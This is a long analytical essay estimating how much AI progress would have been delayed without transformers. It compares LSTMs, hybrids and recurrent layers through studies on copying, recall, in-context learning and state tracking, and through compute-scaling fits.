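$$P(\text{exact copy})\le\frac{2^{M}}{D^{L}}$$

For the phone book this is 2³²⁷⁶⁸/10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴⁵¹. The formula does not include the number of parameters, because training fixes them before the network sees the book. More training and better gates cannot help either, so the state has to grow in proportion to the text.

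The bound is less strict for a single question. If it did not also have to store the names, a state of this size could hold 986 of the 1,000 numbers perfectly, and so answer almost 99% of questions about all 1,000. The bound also assumes random content, but ordinary prose is partly predictable, so it takes fewer bits per word.

Actual networks fail long before they reach the bound. The state of the Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds 553,000 numbers, enough at 16 bits each to store about 266,000 phone numbers. Yet Mamba-2, which also has a large matrix state, started making mistakes on phone books of about 500 tokens. In practice, the limit depends on what the network learns to store.

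Attention avoids the bound because it keeps vectors for every token, so its storage grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues also describe a two-layer transformer that copies long texts. The first layer gives every position a summary of the last *n* tokens. The second finds an earlier position with the same summary as the current one and copies the token that came after it.

Suppose the model is copying "garden gate" letter by letter and has written "garden ga". With *n* = 2, it searches the original text for "ga" and finds two matches, one followed by "r" and one by "t". With *n* = 3, it searches for a space followed by "ga" and finds only the match followed by "t". The method fails only if some sequence of *n* tokens occurs twice. For random text, the probability of such a repeat is below *L*²/*Dⁿ*, where *L* is the length of the text and *D* is the number of possible tokens. For 1,000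 random letters, this upper bound is about 8% with *n* = 5 and 0.3% with *n* = 6.

Transformers that learned to copy from examples seem to use much the same method. Accuracy hardly changed when the test strings contained repeated sequences of up to four tokens, but it began to fall when the repeats were five tokens or longer.

### Copying and look-up in trained networks

In the same study, Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM, Mamba and several transformers to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters, while the LSTM had about 40 million, the largest they managed to train. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. The LSTM did not learn it, even by the more lenient measure of individual letters, though it did learn to copy shorter strings.

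The LSTM's state was large enough, since 300 random letters contain about 1,410 bits, which would fit into forty-five 32-bit numbers. The LSTM failed because it did not learn to use that space during training. This obstacle is less final than the bound, since better gates and training methods might overcome it, and Mamba did learn the task. For the fixed-LSTM version, however, the reason for the failure makes little practical difference.

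The networks also differed in how well they copied strings longer than those they were trained on. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, all of them could copy strings of that length. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba fell to zero on strings only slightly longer than that. One transformer, with a position encoding designed for the task, was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters. Transformers with the more usual rotary encoding did much worse, so attention alone does not guarantee that a network learns a general method for copying.

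The recurrent models handled long strings better when the question came before the text. A model that reads a string before learning which part it has to find must store the whole string, and in that order the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those they had trained on. If the question comes first, the model can ignore everything that does not match. Mamba and the LSTM then handled longer strings perfectly and did better than some of the transformers. A user of a recurrent model could therefore avoid some failures by putting the question before the document, as long as there is only one question.

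Pre-trained models showed the same weakness on more natural material. The smallest Pythia transformer tested copied passages of web text far better than the largest Mamba. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba could not copy any 300-token passage. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba answered questions about short paragraphs about equally well, but Mamba got worse as the paragraphs grew longer. The question-answering test used only 50 questions for each range of lengths.

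Waleffe and colleagues tested larger models on looking up numbers in a phone book. They confirmed that Mamba-2, which has a fixed-size state, is weak at exact look-up, and showed that adding a few attention layers corrects this.

A recurrent model needs little attention because its state already holds the last few tokens. A transformer needs one layer to gather those tokens at each position and another to search for a match. If a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later "Tim" again, an LSTM's state at "Rice" still contains a trace of "Tim", so the key stored there can represent "comes after Tim". One look-up from the second "Tim" then finds "Rice". Merity's 2019 model, which used attention over the stored outputs of an LSTM, had the right structure for this.

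### Recall as part of the loss

Late and blocked capabilities cannot be separated perfectly, because poor recall also raises the loss. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect. They trained 17 models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, and looked for tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text, such as the second "Rice" in the example. They counted a token if it completed a pair that had already occurred in the same text and was rare in the training data. The rarity condition excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize during training.

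Only 6.4% of tokens met this definition, but Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the average loss gap to them. The share ranges from about 40% for convolutions without gates to 100% for some gated ones. Not all of the published shares are easy to reproduce. For Hyena, a gated convolutional network, the published share at about 360 million parameters is 98%, while the printed perplexities imply about two-thirds, which is still most of the gap.

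Adding parameters was a very inefficient remedy. On these tokens, Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43, worse than the 2.41 of a transformer with 70 million.

Attention in three layers was a much better one. The table shows models of about 360 million parameters, where BaseConv is a simplified gated convolution that Arora and colleagues designed to represent the whole family:

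| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| BaseConv, attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |
| The same, attention only at tokens that occurred before | 9.54 | 2.35 |

The model with three full attention layers was better than the transformer and used 18% fewer operations. Even when it used attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, it nearly matched the transformer.

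This evidence is relevant to the convolutional models in the 2017-attention version because they descend from the gated convolutions of Dauphin and colleagues. A convolution gives each distance a fixed weight. If "Rice" came nine tokens ago in one text and ninety in another, the network needs a separate way to handle each case. In a synthetic test with many look-ups per text, two-layer convolutional models needed vectors with at least as many entries as the text had tokens, up to 512, while attention needed only 64 entries at every length. The argument about fixed weights does not apply to an LSTM, which sets its gates from the text it reads. But an LSTM would be unlikely to do well on many look-ups because its state is smaller.

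If failed recall also causes much of the plain LSTM's excess loss on later tokens, adding attention should remove that part of the loss and so lower the compute multiple.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 became famous for in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this ability depends on the network or the data.

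The experiment used handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labeled images, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. A character always had the same label, so the network could memorize the labels. In most sequences, however, the ninth image's character also occurred three times among the eight examples, so the network could look up the answer instead. In the test, the network saw two new characters, four times each, with the arbitrary labels 0 and 1, and then had to label another image of one of them.

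Without the transformer, progress might have stalled on in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the input. Chan and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks to label images of handwritten characters, then tested whether they could label new characters after seeing a few labeled examples in the input. The transformers learned to do this if the training data resembled language in two ways: characters came in clusters, and many characters were rare. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never did better than chance, even after a wide search over training settings.

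The experiment put the LSTM at a disadvantage, so the result is less damning than it seems. The recurrent networks had the same depth and width as the transformer, whose standard version had 12 layers and vectors of only 64 numbers. An LSTM with many narrow layers is hard to train, and a laboratory would normally choose fewer, wider ones. The LSTM was also worse at memorizing the labels, which suggests it had learned poorly in general, and the test itself requires little memory.

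Other evidence contradicts the stronger claim that recurrent networks cannot learn in context. In 2016, researchers trained LSTMs to do so by making every training sequence a new small learning problem. *Exploring the Relationship Between Model Architecture and In-Context Learning Ability* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) tested thirteen kinds of network, including recurrent ones, on synthetic problems. All of them could learn in context under some conditions, though they differed in how many examples they needed and how reliable they were.

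Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used a harder task that is closer to text. They generated random artificial languages, each from a small machine that moves between states and writes a symbol at every move. They gave each model several strings from a new language and tested how well it predicted the continuation of further strings. Transformers did much better than LSTMs and newer recurrent and convolutional models, even those that had done about as well as transformers on simpler in-context problems.

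The transformers had learned attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the same few symbols and collect what came next. Akyürek and colleagues call these n-gram heads. Adding them by hand to recurrent and convolutional models improved those models' performance on the artificial languages. It also lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats of loss, in models with 340 million parameters. Transformers gained from the added heads as well.

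These heads do nearly the same thing as the copying method described above, so in-context learning seems to depend largely on look-up. If so, adding some attention to a recurrent model would restore much of it. The experiments showed that the heads helped, but not that they removed every difference, so it is unclear whether attention would restore all of it. Mamba-2's early failure on multiple-choice questions also shows that a recurrent model may need more training to follow a format that a transformer picks up quickly.

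### Retrieval during reasoning

Writing out its reasoning before answering can help a model solve harder problems, but it does not make up for a recurrent network's small memory. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that if the network's memory grows more slowly than the text, then beyond some length the network cannot reliably find a given item in the text, however many intermediate steps it writes. It writes those steps after reading the text, so it can write down only what its memory still contains.

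Some problems need look-ups even though they do not seem to be about memory. One is deciding whether a graph, a set of points joined by links, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two points. Suppose that every ordinary point is linked to one of two hubs, and that the last link in the list joins two neighbouring points. This link completes a tree if the two points belong to different hubs, but closes a loop if they share one. Because the last link could join any two neighbours, a model that reads the list once has to remember whether each pair of neighbours shares a hub.

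Wen and colleagues trained small models of 0.5 to 2 million parameters on this problem, with 16, 32 or 64 points. None could solve it without intermediate steps. With intermediate steps, the transformers did well at every size, while Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the number of points grew. Mamba with one transformer layer on top did about as well as a pure transformer. This fits their theory, which shows that a recurrent network with a single attention layer can, in principle, carry out any computation that takes a reasonable number of steps.

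Wen and colleagues then used questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They tested three models with about 1.3 billion parameters each: a transformer, a Mamba model that had learned from it, and a hybrid with four attention layers. They kept only the 350 questions that all three models answered correctly from the two relevant paragraphs, then added up to six irrelevant ones in random order. Mamba's accuracy fell the most, and the hybrid did significantly better. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy was stable, so the longer text alone did not cause the drop.

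Later hybrids are less reassuring. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid had trouble with several documents, and MiniMax's hybrids had trouble with multi-step reasoning. Adding one or a few attention layers reliably restores the ability to do a single look-up. The evidence is mixed for long sequences in which each look-up depends on earlier ones, and results vary with the kind of recurrent layer.

### Prompts, documents, code and agents

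No one has trained a large LSTM with attention and tested it on the tasks people now use language models for, so the claims below are inferences from smaller experiments.

Few-shot prompting would probably have appeared in the 2017-attention version, though later than 2020. It needs a model that can match a new case with earlier examples, and an attention layer can easily handle a prompt of a few hundred words. In the fixed-LSTM version, few-shot prompting would have been weak and unreliable. Laboratories would have depended longer on fine-tuning, which worked well with plain LSTMs. An assistant that follows instructions would still have been possible, since instructions are often short and fine-tuning can teach a model to follow them.

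With long documents, a plain LSTM might summarize the main theme but would often get names, dates and figures wrong. One way around this without attention is to let the model search the text. Wen and colleagues had recurrent models write a search pattern, which an ordinary program looked up in the text, adding the result to what the model had written. With this help, Mamba solved the tree problem almost perfectly. The method would not have worked immediately, because there was no existing text from which a model could learn to write such searches. But researchers with only LSTMs would have had a strong incentive to produce some.

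Programming depends on exact recall more than most writing does. A function's name may appear hundreds of lines before its next use, and a single wrong character can break the program. The copying results suggest that plain LSTMs would write short functions passably but fail in large projects. A few attention layers should remove this obstacle. At the end of training, Olmo Hybrid was ahead of its transformer counterpart in programming.

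Agents that work through many steps are the most doubtful case. They have to refer back to file names, error messages and their own earlier decisions, and mistakes add up. If a task needs 50 look-ups and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 50 succeed only 36% of the time. If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, all 50 succeed 95% of the time. A weakness that hardly affects ordinary tests could therefore delay useful agents considerably. However, agents can reopen a file instead of remembering it, so they depend less on memory than a model that reads everything once. Kimi K3's results on long programming tasks suggest that a good hybrid can do such work, but its recurrent layers are far better than those of 2017.

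### What recurrent networks do better

LSTMs have an advantage over transformers on some tasks. Suppose a model reads a description of 1,000 swaps among five cups and has to work out their final order. An LSTM can update the order after each swap, using very little memory. A transformer has to combine all the swaps within a fixed number of layers. If each layer can merge neighbouring groups of swaps in pairs, 1,000 swaps need 10 layers and a million need 20. The necessary depth grows with the length of the text, and complexity theorists believe that no fixed depth is enough for every length.

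*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that Mamba and similar linear recurrences share transformers' difficulty in tracking long sequences of swaps. These models carry a state, but they update each entry only by multiplying it by a number and adding to it. Multiplying numbers gives the same result in any order, whereas the order of swaps matters. In the experiments, a simple one-layer non-linear recurrent network could track these sequences, while transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences became longer.

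The newer linear layers can avoid part of this limitation. A network can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by multiplying its memory by −1 at each 1 and leaving it unchanged at each 0. Mamba could not do this because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) allowed negative multipliers, and the networks then learned the task.

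The same change lets the delta rule perform a swap. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its state by *I* − β*kk*ᵀ. With β = 2 and the key *k* = (1, −1)/√2, this is

$$I-2kk^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the earlier example of a red door and a green gate, multiplying the state by this matrix swaps the two colours. With β at most 1, the layer can erase one of them but not swap them. A recurrence can therefore track swaps and still train in parallel, so the LSTM's advantage over the newest linear layers is smaller than its advantage over Mamba.

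It is unclear how much this matters for language. Jelassi and colleagues point to an experiment in which LSTMs easily kept track of one changing value in unfamiliar sequences and transformers did not. But Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers were better at learning new artificial languages from examples, although in theory they cannot recognize some languages of this type. Transformers can also track the cups by writing out their order after every swap. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can reproduce the answers of any recurrent network of the kind they study, though it needs more steps. The reverse does not hold. Recurrent networks therefore have a real advantage in state tracking, but it is mostly one of efficiency.

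### The cost of long reasoning

Recurrent networks have a clearer advantage when they generate text. To write the next token, a transformer must read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, so each token takes more work than the last. A recurrent layer reads and updates a state of fixed size. With the layer sizes in Olmo Hybrid, the recurrent state takes up less memory than the keys and values once the text exceeds about 270 tokens.

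The saving can be roughly estimated for a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 such layers that is writing 32 texts at once, each already 32,000 tokens long. At two bytes per number, the parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip reads them once for all 32 texts. If every layer uses attention, the keys and values take up another 137 gigabytes, while the states of a purely recurrent model take up about 1 gigabyte. A hybrid with attention in every fourth layer needs about 35 gigabytes for its keys, values and states. In total, the transformer reads about 10 times as much memory per step as the recurrent model and 3 times as much as the hybrid. For a single short text, the difference almost disappears, because the parameters take up most of the memory.

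Recurrent models could have favoured the development of systems that reason at length before they answer. These systems generate many thousands of tokens per question, both in use and when they train on their own attempts. With recurrent models, laboratories could have afforded longer reasoning or more attempts for the same money, and might have had a reason to try this approach earlier.

The extra reasoning would have helped more on some problems than on others. A plain recurrent network gradually loses the details of its own earlier steps, as it does with the details of a document. It could do well on problems that need little working memory, such as following a procedure or searching one possibility at a time, especially if it restated important results as it went. It would do badly on a long proof that refers back to dozens of earlier lines. A hybrid could look those lines up and still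 keep about three-quarters of the saving in this example, so the saving on long reasoning is a better argument for the 2017-attention and continued-research versions than for the fixed-LSTM version.

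## Estimates of the delay in compute and in years

Some capabilities, such as exact recall of a long random text, are out of reach for a fixed-size state whatever the compute. Most others would have come late, and the compute multiple shows roughly how late. Suppose a network needs *m* times as much compute as a transformer for the same loss, and the compute that laboratories can afford grows by a factor *g* every year. They then have to wait until it has grown *m*-fold:

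$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute is 17 times larger after two years and 69 times larger after three, so a multiple of 77 takes slightly more than three years to reach. The delay is much less uncertain than the multiple because it depends on the multiple's logarithm. If *m* is wrong by a factor of two, the delay changes by only half a year. A network that uses its chips half as efficiently as a transformer adds another half a year to the delay.

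Laboratories would also have kept improving their data and training methods. If those improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, the delay shrinks to ln *m* / (ln *g* + ln *a*). The table gives the delay in years for several values of *m*.

| Compute multiple | Compute growth only | Other improvements of 1.57-fold a year | Other improvements of 2.83-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
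| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 77 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 352 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 12,000 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The rate of 1.57 comes from the September 2026 experiment on better recipes and data for transformers. The estimates of Gundlach and colleagues imply a similar rate. Excluding the change of network, their remaining factors of 3.7 and 2.6 combine to about 1.5-fold a year over the six years to 2023. The rate of 2.83 is the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* for all algorithmic progress, which means the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months. It is too high for this purpose because it includes the transformer's own contribution. Both columns assume that the other improvements help a recurrent network as much as they help a transformer.

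### A delay that grows

If the multiple grows with compute, the delay depends on the date. According to the fits of Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM trained with the compute of a notable 2023 model performs as well as a modern transformer trained with 365 times less compute. Laboratories had that smaller amount available 4.2 years earlier, so a world with only plain LSTMs would have been 4.2 years behind in 2023.

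Without the transformer, laboratories would match the 2023 transformer more than 4.2 years late, because the gap between the LSTM and the transformer keeps widening while they catch up. They would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match it, which would take 5.8 years. The compute multiple at the LSTM's compute gives the lag at a given date, and the multiple at the transformer's compute gives the delay of a particular model.

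The ratio of the two exponents, 0.067 to 0.093, implies that with plain LSTMs the field would advance at about 72% of the real pace and fall behind by another 0.28 years every year. If the exponents were equal, the lag would stay constant.

### The estimate from historical models

The 7.2-fold multiple that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from published models is much smaller. Their formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its publication date:

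$$L=s\left(\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}\right)$$

The effective size and effective data grow every year to represent improvements in algorithms. The number *s* is 1 for other networks and below 1 for transformers. In a fit to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, the transformers' reducible loss was 4.6% lower (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%).

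A 4.6% reduction in loss is equivalent to a factor of 7.2 in compute, because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit. The interval for this factor, 3.3 to 45.7, corresponds to a delay of 0.8 to 2.7 years, with a central estimate of 1.4 years. These figures are for training runs of 10²⁵ operations. At 10²² operations the factor is 6.6, so it hardly depends on scale.

Ho and colleagues describe the gain as "nearly two years of algorithmic progress in the field", and Epoch AI repeated this in its summary of the work. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 7 is about a fifth of that, or 1.8 years. This is how long researchers would need to find an equal gain by other means if compute stood still, whereas the 1.4 years is how long compute growth would take to make up for the gain if research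 stood still. If both continued at the estimated rates, the delay would be 0.8 years.

The estimate of 7.2 may be too low, at least for plain LSTMs. The formula has only one *s*, which averages over small and large models even if the real advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted left-out models about as well as the version they chose, so their data don't show whether the advantage grows.

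Averaging explains at most part of the difference from the experiments on web text. About 80% of the historical models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations. Over that range, the fits by Gundlach and colleagues give multiples of about 20 to 340, all above 7.2. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that the 127 other models include newer designs than the LSTM, so the comparison doesn't match any one version of the imagined world.

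Ho and colleagues also didn't control for how much earlier text each model could read, so their comparison may miss part of what the transformer made possible. They note that transformers might have a larger advantage in tests with more than 1,000 tokens. By their rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from better algorithms.

### Three other estimates

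The largest of the older figures comes from translation. As Ho and colleagues report, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translation model with 61 times less compute. This figure is probably the source of the factor of 60 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues.

A compute multiple of 61 would mean a delay of 2.9 years, but that multiple comes from a comparison with a 2014 system that had no attention, and it includes three years of other improvements. It is far too high for the 2017-attention version, since RNMT+, an LSTM translator with attention, tied with the transformer.

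Gundlach and colleagues also cite Sanderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated that replacing LSTMs with transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ operations, which corresponds to 2.1 to 2.8 years. Their estimate agrees fairly well with the multiple of 49 that the fits on web text give for an LSTM with 10¹⁹ operations. This is modestly reassuring, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a hundredfold to reach that scale.

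Parker Whitfill (2025) raised a problem with estimates based on historical models. The formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Some have better algorithms and data than others, and if those laboratories also have more compute, the fit can fail to separate the two advantages. An Epoch AI article reports that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress as much as nine times slower. Its writer, who worked on the criticized estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

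The criticism weakens the estimate of "two years" more than the estimate of 1.4 years. If algorithms improved nine times more slowly, a 7.2-fold gain would represent about 17 years of algorithmic progress, but compute growth would still make up for it in 1.4 years. The 7.2 figure could also be biased. Laboratories with good software may have adopted the transformer earlier, in which case *s* includes some of their other advantages and 7.2 is too high. This would counteract the two effects that may make 7.2 too low, and nobody has measured which is larger.

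### Matching GPT-3 with plain LSTMs

GPT-3 shows how large the delay could become in the fixed-LSTM version. Its training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. According to the fits on web text, a modern transformer with that much compute has a reducible loss of

$$86.2\times(3.14\times10^{23})^{-0.093}\approx0.56$$

and an LSTM needs

$$\left(\frac{39.7}{0.56}\right)^{1/0.067}\approx4\times10^{27}$$

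operations to reach it. That is about 12,000 times as much compute, or 6.7 years of growth. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, so its LSTM counterpart would arrive in early 2027.

This is an extreme extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ operations, 40 billion times fewer than this calculation requires. Epoch AI had already called it heroic to extend the same curves to 10²³ operations. The fits also describe only single-layer LSTMs, which nobody would train with 10²⁷ operations.

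The answer depends most on the gap between the exponents, so the next table shows the results for other gaps. The LSTM's fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays the same throughout.

| Gap between the exponents | LSTM's exponent | Compute multiple | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% wider | −0.0605 | 220,000 | 8.7 |
| As fitted | −0.067 | 12,000 | 6.7 |
| 25% narrower | −0.0735 | 1,200 | 5.0 |
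| Half as wide | −0.080 | 160 | 3.6 |
| None | −0.093 | 7 | 1.4 |

The compute multiple varies by a factor of about 30,000 and the delay by a factor of six. If a deeper, better-tuned LSTM halved the measured gap, which seems possible, GPT-3 would have come less than four years late. In the last row, where the curves differ only in height, the result happens to agree with the estimate from historical models.

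The calculation also assumes an efficient modern transformer, but OpenAI followed the 2020 advice on model size and gave GPT-3 too many parameters for its 300 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' loss formula implies that a model with a better balance of parameters and data could have matched GPT-3 with a third of the compute. If we also use the curve for their retro transformer, which is probably closer to GPT-3's recipe, an LSTM needs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The multiple falls to about 900 and the delay to 4.8 years. This estimate assumes that the people training LSTMs would have balanced size and data correctly, but they might well have made the same mistake.

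### The delay with attention and with further research

There is no measured compute curve for LSTMs with attention, so any estimate for the 2017-attention version needs an additional assumption. That assumption can be based on Merity's experiment, in which attention in a single layer closed 56% to 88% of the loss gap to transformers.

At GPT-3's compute, the fits give reducible losses of 0.56 for the transformer and 1.06 for the plain LSTM. If attention closes 56% of this gap at every scale, an LSTM with attention needs about 70 times GPT-3's compute to match the transformer, which is a delay of 3.0 years. If it closes 88%, the LSTM needs about 3 times GPT-3's compute, and the delay is 0.8 years.

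The share could rise or fall with scale. Other comparisons suggest similar or shorter delays, though at much lower compute. The multiple of 6.8 for large lightweight convolutions, which had no self-attention, corresponds to a delay of 1.4 years, and the tie in translation corresponds to no delay.

Inefficient use of hardware would lengthen the delay. The doubled GPU time of RNMT+, for example, would add half a year, though a laboratory that chose quasi-recurrent layers would avoid most of that.

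In the continued-research version, the delay depends mainly on when researchers find a good design. Until then, they are as far behind as in the 2017-attention version. Once they find one, they can catch up within a year or two, because the compute to train the new network at the current scale already exists. Recent hybrids match or slightly beat transformers at about GPT-3's compute, so the remaining compute multiple could be close to 1. If the first large models were poorly tuned and wasted half their compute, they would be half a year late.

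Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly non-transformer networks improved. Their central estimate was a doubling of efficiency every 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models together, but the 95% interval includes no progress at all. If the central estimate were right, research on recurrent networks alone would have continued to bring rapid improvement. The interval is so wide that the estimate is little help in dating the discovery.

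| Version | Compute multiple at GPT-3's compute | GPT-3's delay in years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-LSTM | 12,000 (1,200 to 220,000) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.7) | Fits on small models, with the gap in exponents varied by 25% |
| 2017-attention | 3 to 70 | 0.8 to 3.0 | The same fits, with Merity's gain from attention |
| Continued-research, after researchers find a good design | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | Recent hybrids, with an allowance for poor tuning |

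The ranges show what follows from the stated assumptions and are not confidence intervals. The second row is subject to all the uncertainty in the first. The delays account only for growth in compute, so other improvements would shorten them.

### The argument between Branwen and Christiano

The 2021 exchange between Branwen and Christiano followed a published conversation in which Christiano and two writers on AI risk, Cotra and Yudkowsky, debated whether AI would advance along steady trends or jump when someone had the right idea. Christiano said it would generally count in favour of Yudkowsky's view if adding layers to existing networks stopped working and a clever idea then led to dramatic results. Whether the transformer was such an idea therefore mattered to both sides.

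Christiano did not think the transformer caused a very sudden advance, because its measured advantage was not large enough. He accepted that an innovation could cause one if older methods stopped improving at 10²⁵ operations, researchers already had enough compute for 10³⁰, and the new method was more than ten times as efficient.

Branwen replied that recurrent networks were "not a tweak or two away" from transformers and could not make good use of more compute. He argued that almost nobody had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs floundered beyond that size. In his view, without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent ten million dollars on a recurrent GPT-3, seen poor results, and stopped, and other companies would not have built their large models. He thought the history of recurrent networks after 2017 showed this.

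Christiano called this a bad guess at the counterfactual. He expected progress to become smoother as a field grows.

Branwen's claim about size is wrong as stated. The LSTM that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained in 2016 had about 220 million parameters even without its output layer, and RNMT+ had 379 million in total. Branwen was closer to the truth about compute, since training the LSTM took roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 6,000 times fewer than training GPT-3.

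Branwen applied the exponents that Droppo and Elibol had measured in speech to GPT-3's scale and estimated that the transformer had a 6.4-fold advantage, equivalent to a delay of 1.3 years. He regarded this as a lower limit because the speech models were already near their irreducible loss and the task was too easy to show the difference.

The later fits on web text give more support to Branwen, who had wondered whether a recurrent GPT-3 would work even as well as GPT-2. By these fits, a plain LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would match a modern transformer trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-2's size (1.5 billion parameters) on about 40 billion tokens. Branwen's guess therefore seems good for a plain LSTM.

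Progress might still have continued without the transformer. No experiment has found a plateau in LSTMs, although the models were too small to rule one out. In the fits, ten times more compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by 14%, compared with 19% for a transformer. A company would therefore get a smaller return from spending more on LSTMs, but still some return. Adding attention would probably improve it, and Branwen's argument is based on networks without attention. He pointed out that no "magic RNNs" had appeared by 2021. They have appeared since, though only with the help of transformer research.

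### A forecast from 2020

A year earlier, a commenter in an online discussion of GPT-2 was about 80% confident that within three years people could match the best language models of the time without transformers, for example with convolutional networks, LSTMs and better training. The writer whose essay had started the discussion disagreed, arguing that researchers had tried exactly that for years before the transformer and now had less reason to try.

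At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute grows 69-fold in three years. Compute growth alone would therefore make the forecast come true if the multiple was below 69, and better training would allow a larger multiple. The forecast looks quite reasonable for LSTMs with attention, because their multiple is roughly estimated at 3 to 70 at GPT-3's compute, and the best models of early 2020 were smaller than GPT-3.

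None of the LSTM or convolutional language models compared above had reached that level by early 2023. If new recurrent layers also count, the forecast was nearly right, since the Mamba models of late 2023 matched the perplexity of transformers larger than GPT-2.

The missed deadline is weak evidence about a world without transformers because, as the essay's writer explained, few people used large amounts of compute on LSTMs after 2020. They already had transformers, which worked. The writer also changed position within about a year. After OpenAI published its scaling studies in 2020, the writer found it more plausible that LSTMs would behave like GPT-2 with far more compute and data.

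### If compute had grown more slowly

Branwen's strongest argument is that disappointing results would have ended the spending. All the estimates above assume that laboratories without the transformer would have had the same compute. If he was right, the loss of investment would have mattered more than the choice of network.

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, laboratories need six years to reach 4,750 times the compute available in 2017. The table gives the delay in years for a model that needs that much compute, if compute in the imagined world starts at the same level in 2017 and then grows more slowly.

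| Yearly growth in compute | Multiple of 1 | Multiple of 7.2 | Multiple of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 2-fold | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.3 |

If compute had only doubled every year, a network as good as the transformer would still have come six years late. Slower growth would also have increased the delay from using a worse network, because the extra compute it needed would have taken longer to become available.

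The history gives some support to both views. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has doubled roughly every six months since the start of deep learning, so rapid growth began well before the transformer. But their illustration of the trend also includes a sharp rise around 2018 and 2019, when GPT-2 drew attention to large language models, before growth returned to its earlier rate. Companies also had commercial reasons to improve recurrent networks; Google's translator, for example, ran on LSTMs. It is much less clear that those reasons would have justified training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A fall from 4.1-fold to 3-fold growth seems plausible, and that alone would cause a longer delay than the lower estimate for the 2017-attention version.

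### Finding the transformer late

People in the imagined world could also invent the transformer later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that growing compute would make this more likely. When a method's advantage increases with scale, even a bad version eventually beats a well-tuned rival. A very poor transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but that would still be too large a difference to overlook.

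The fits on web text can illustrate this. Suppose someone's first transformer is badly made and wastes nine-tenths of its compute. A good transformer is 7 times as efficient as an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations, so the bad one is less efficient than the LSTM, and its inventor may give up. At 10¹⁷ operations, the bad one is 1.4 times as efficient as the LSTM, which the inventor might attribute to luck. It is 5 times as efficient at 10¹⁹ operations and 36 times as efficient at the compute of notable models in 2023.

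Someone still has to try the idea at a large enough scale. Researchers usually test new networks in small runs, but the compute used in small runs also grows over time. By 2023, an experiment with a thousandth of a notable model's compute would have used about 10¹⁹ operations, enough to make even this bad transformer stand out.

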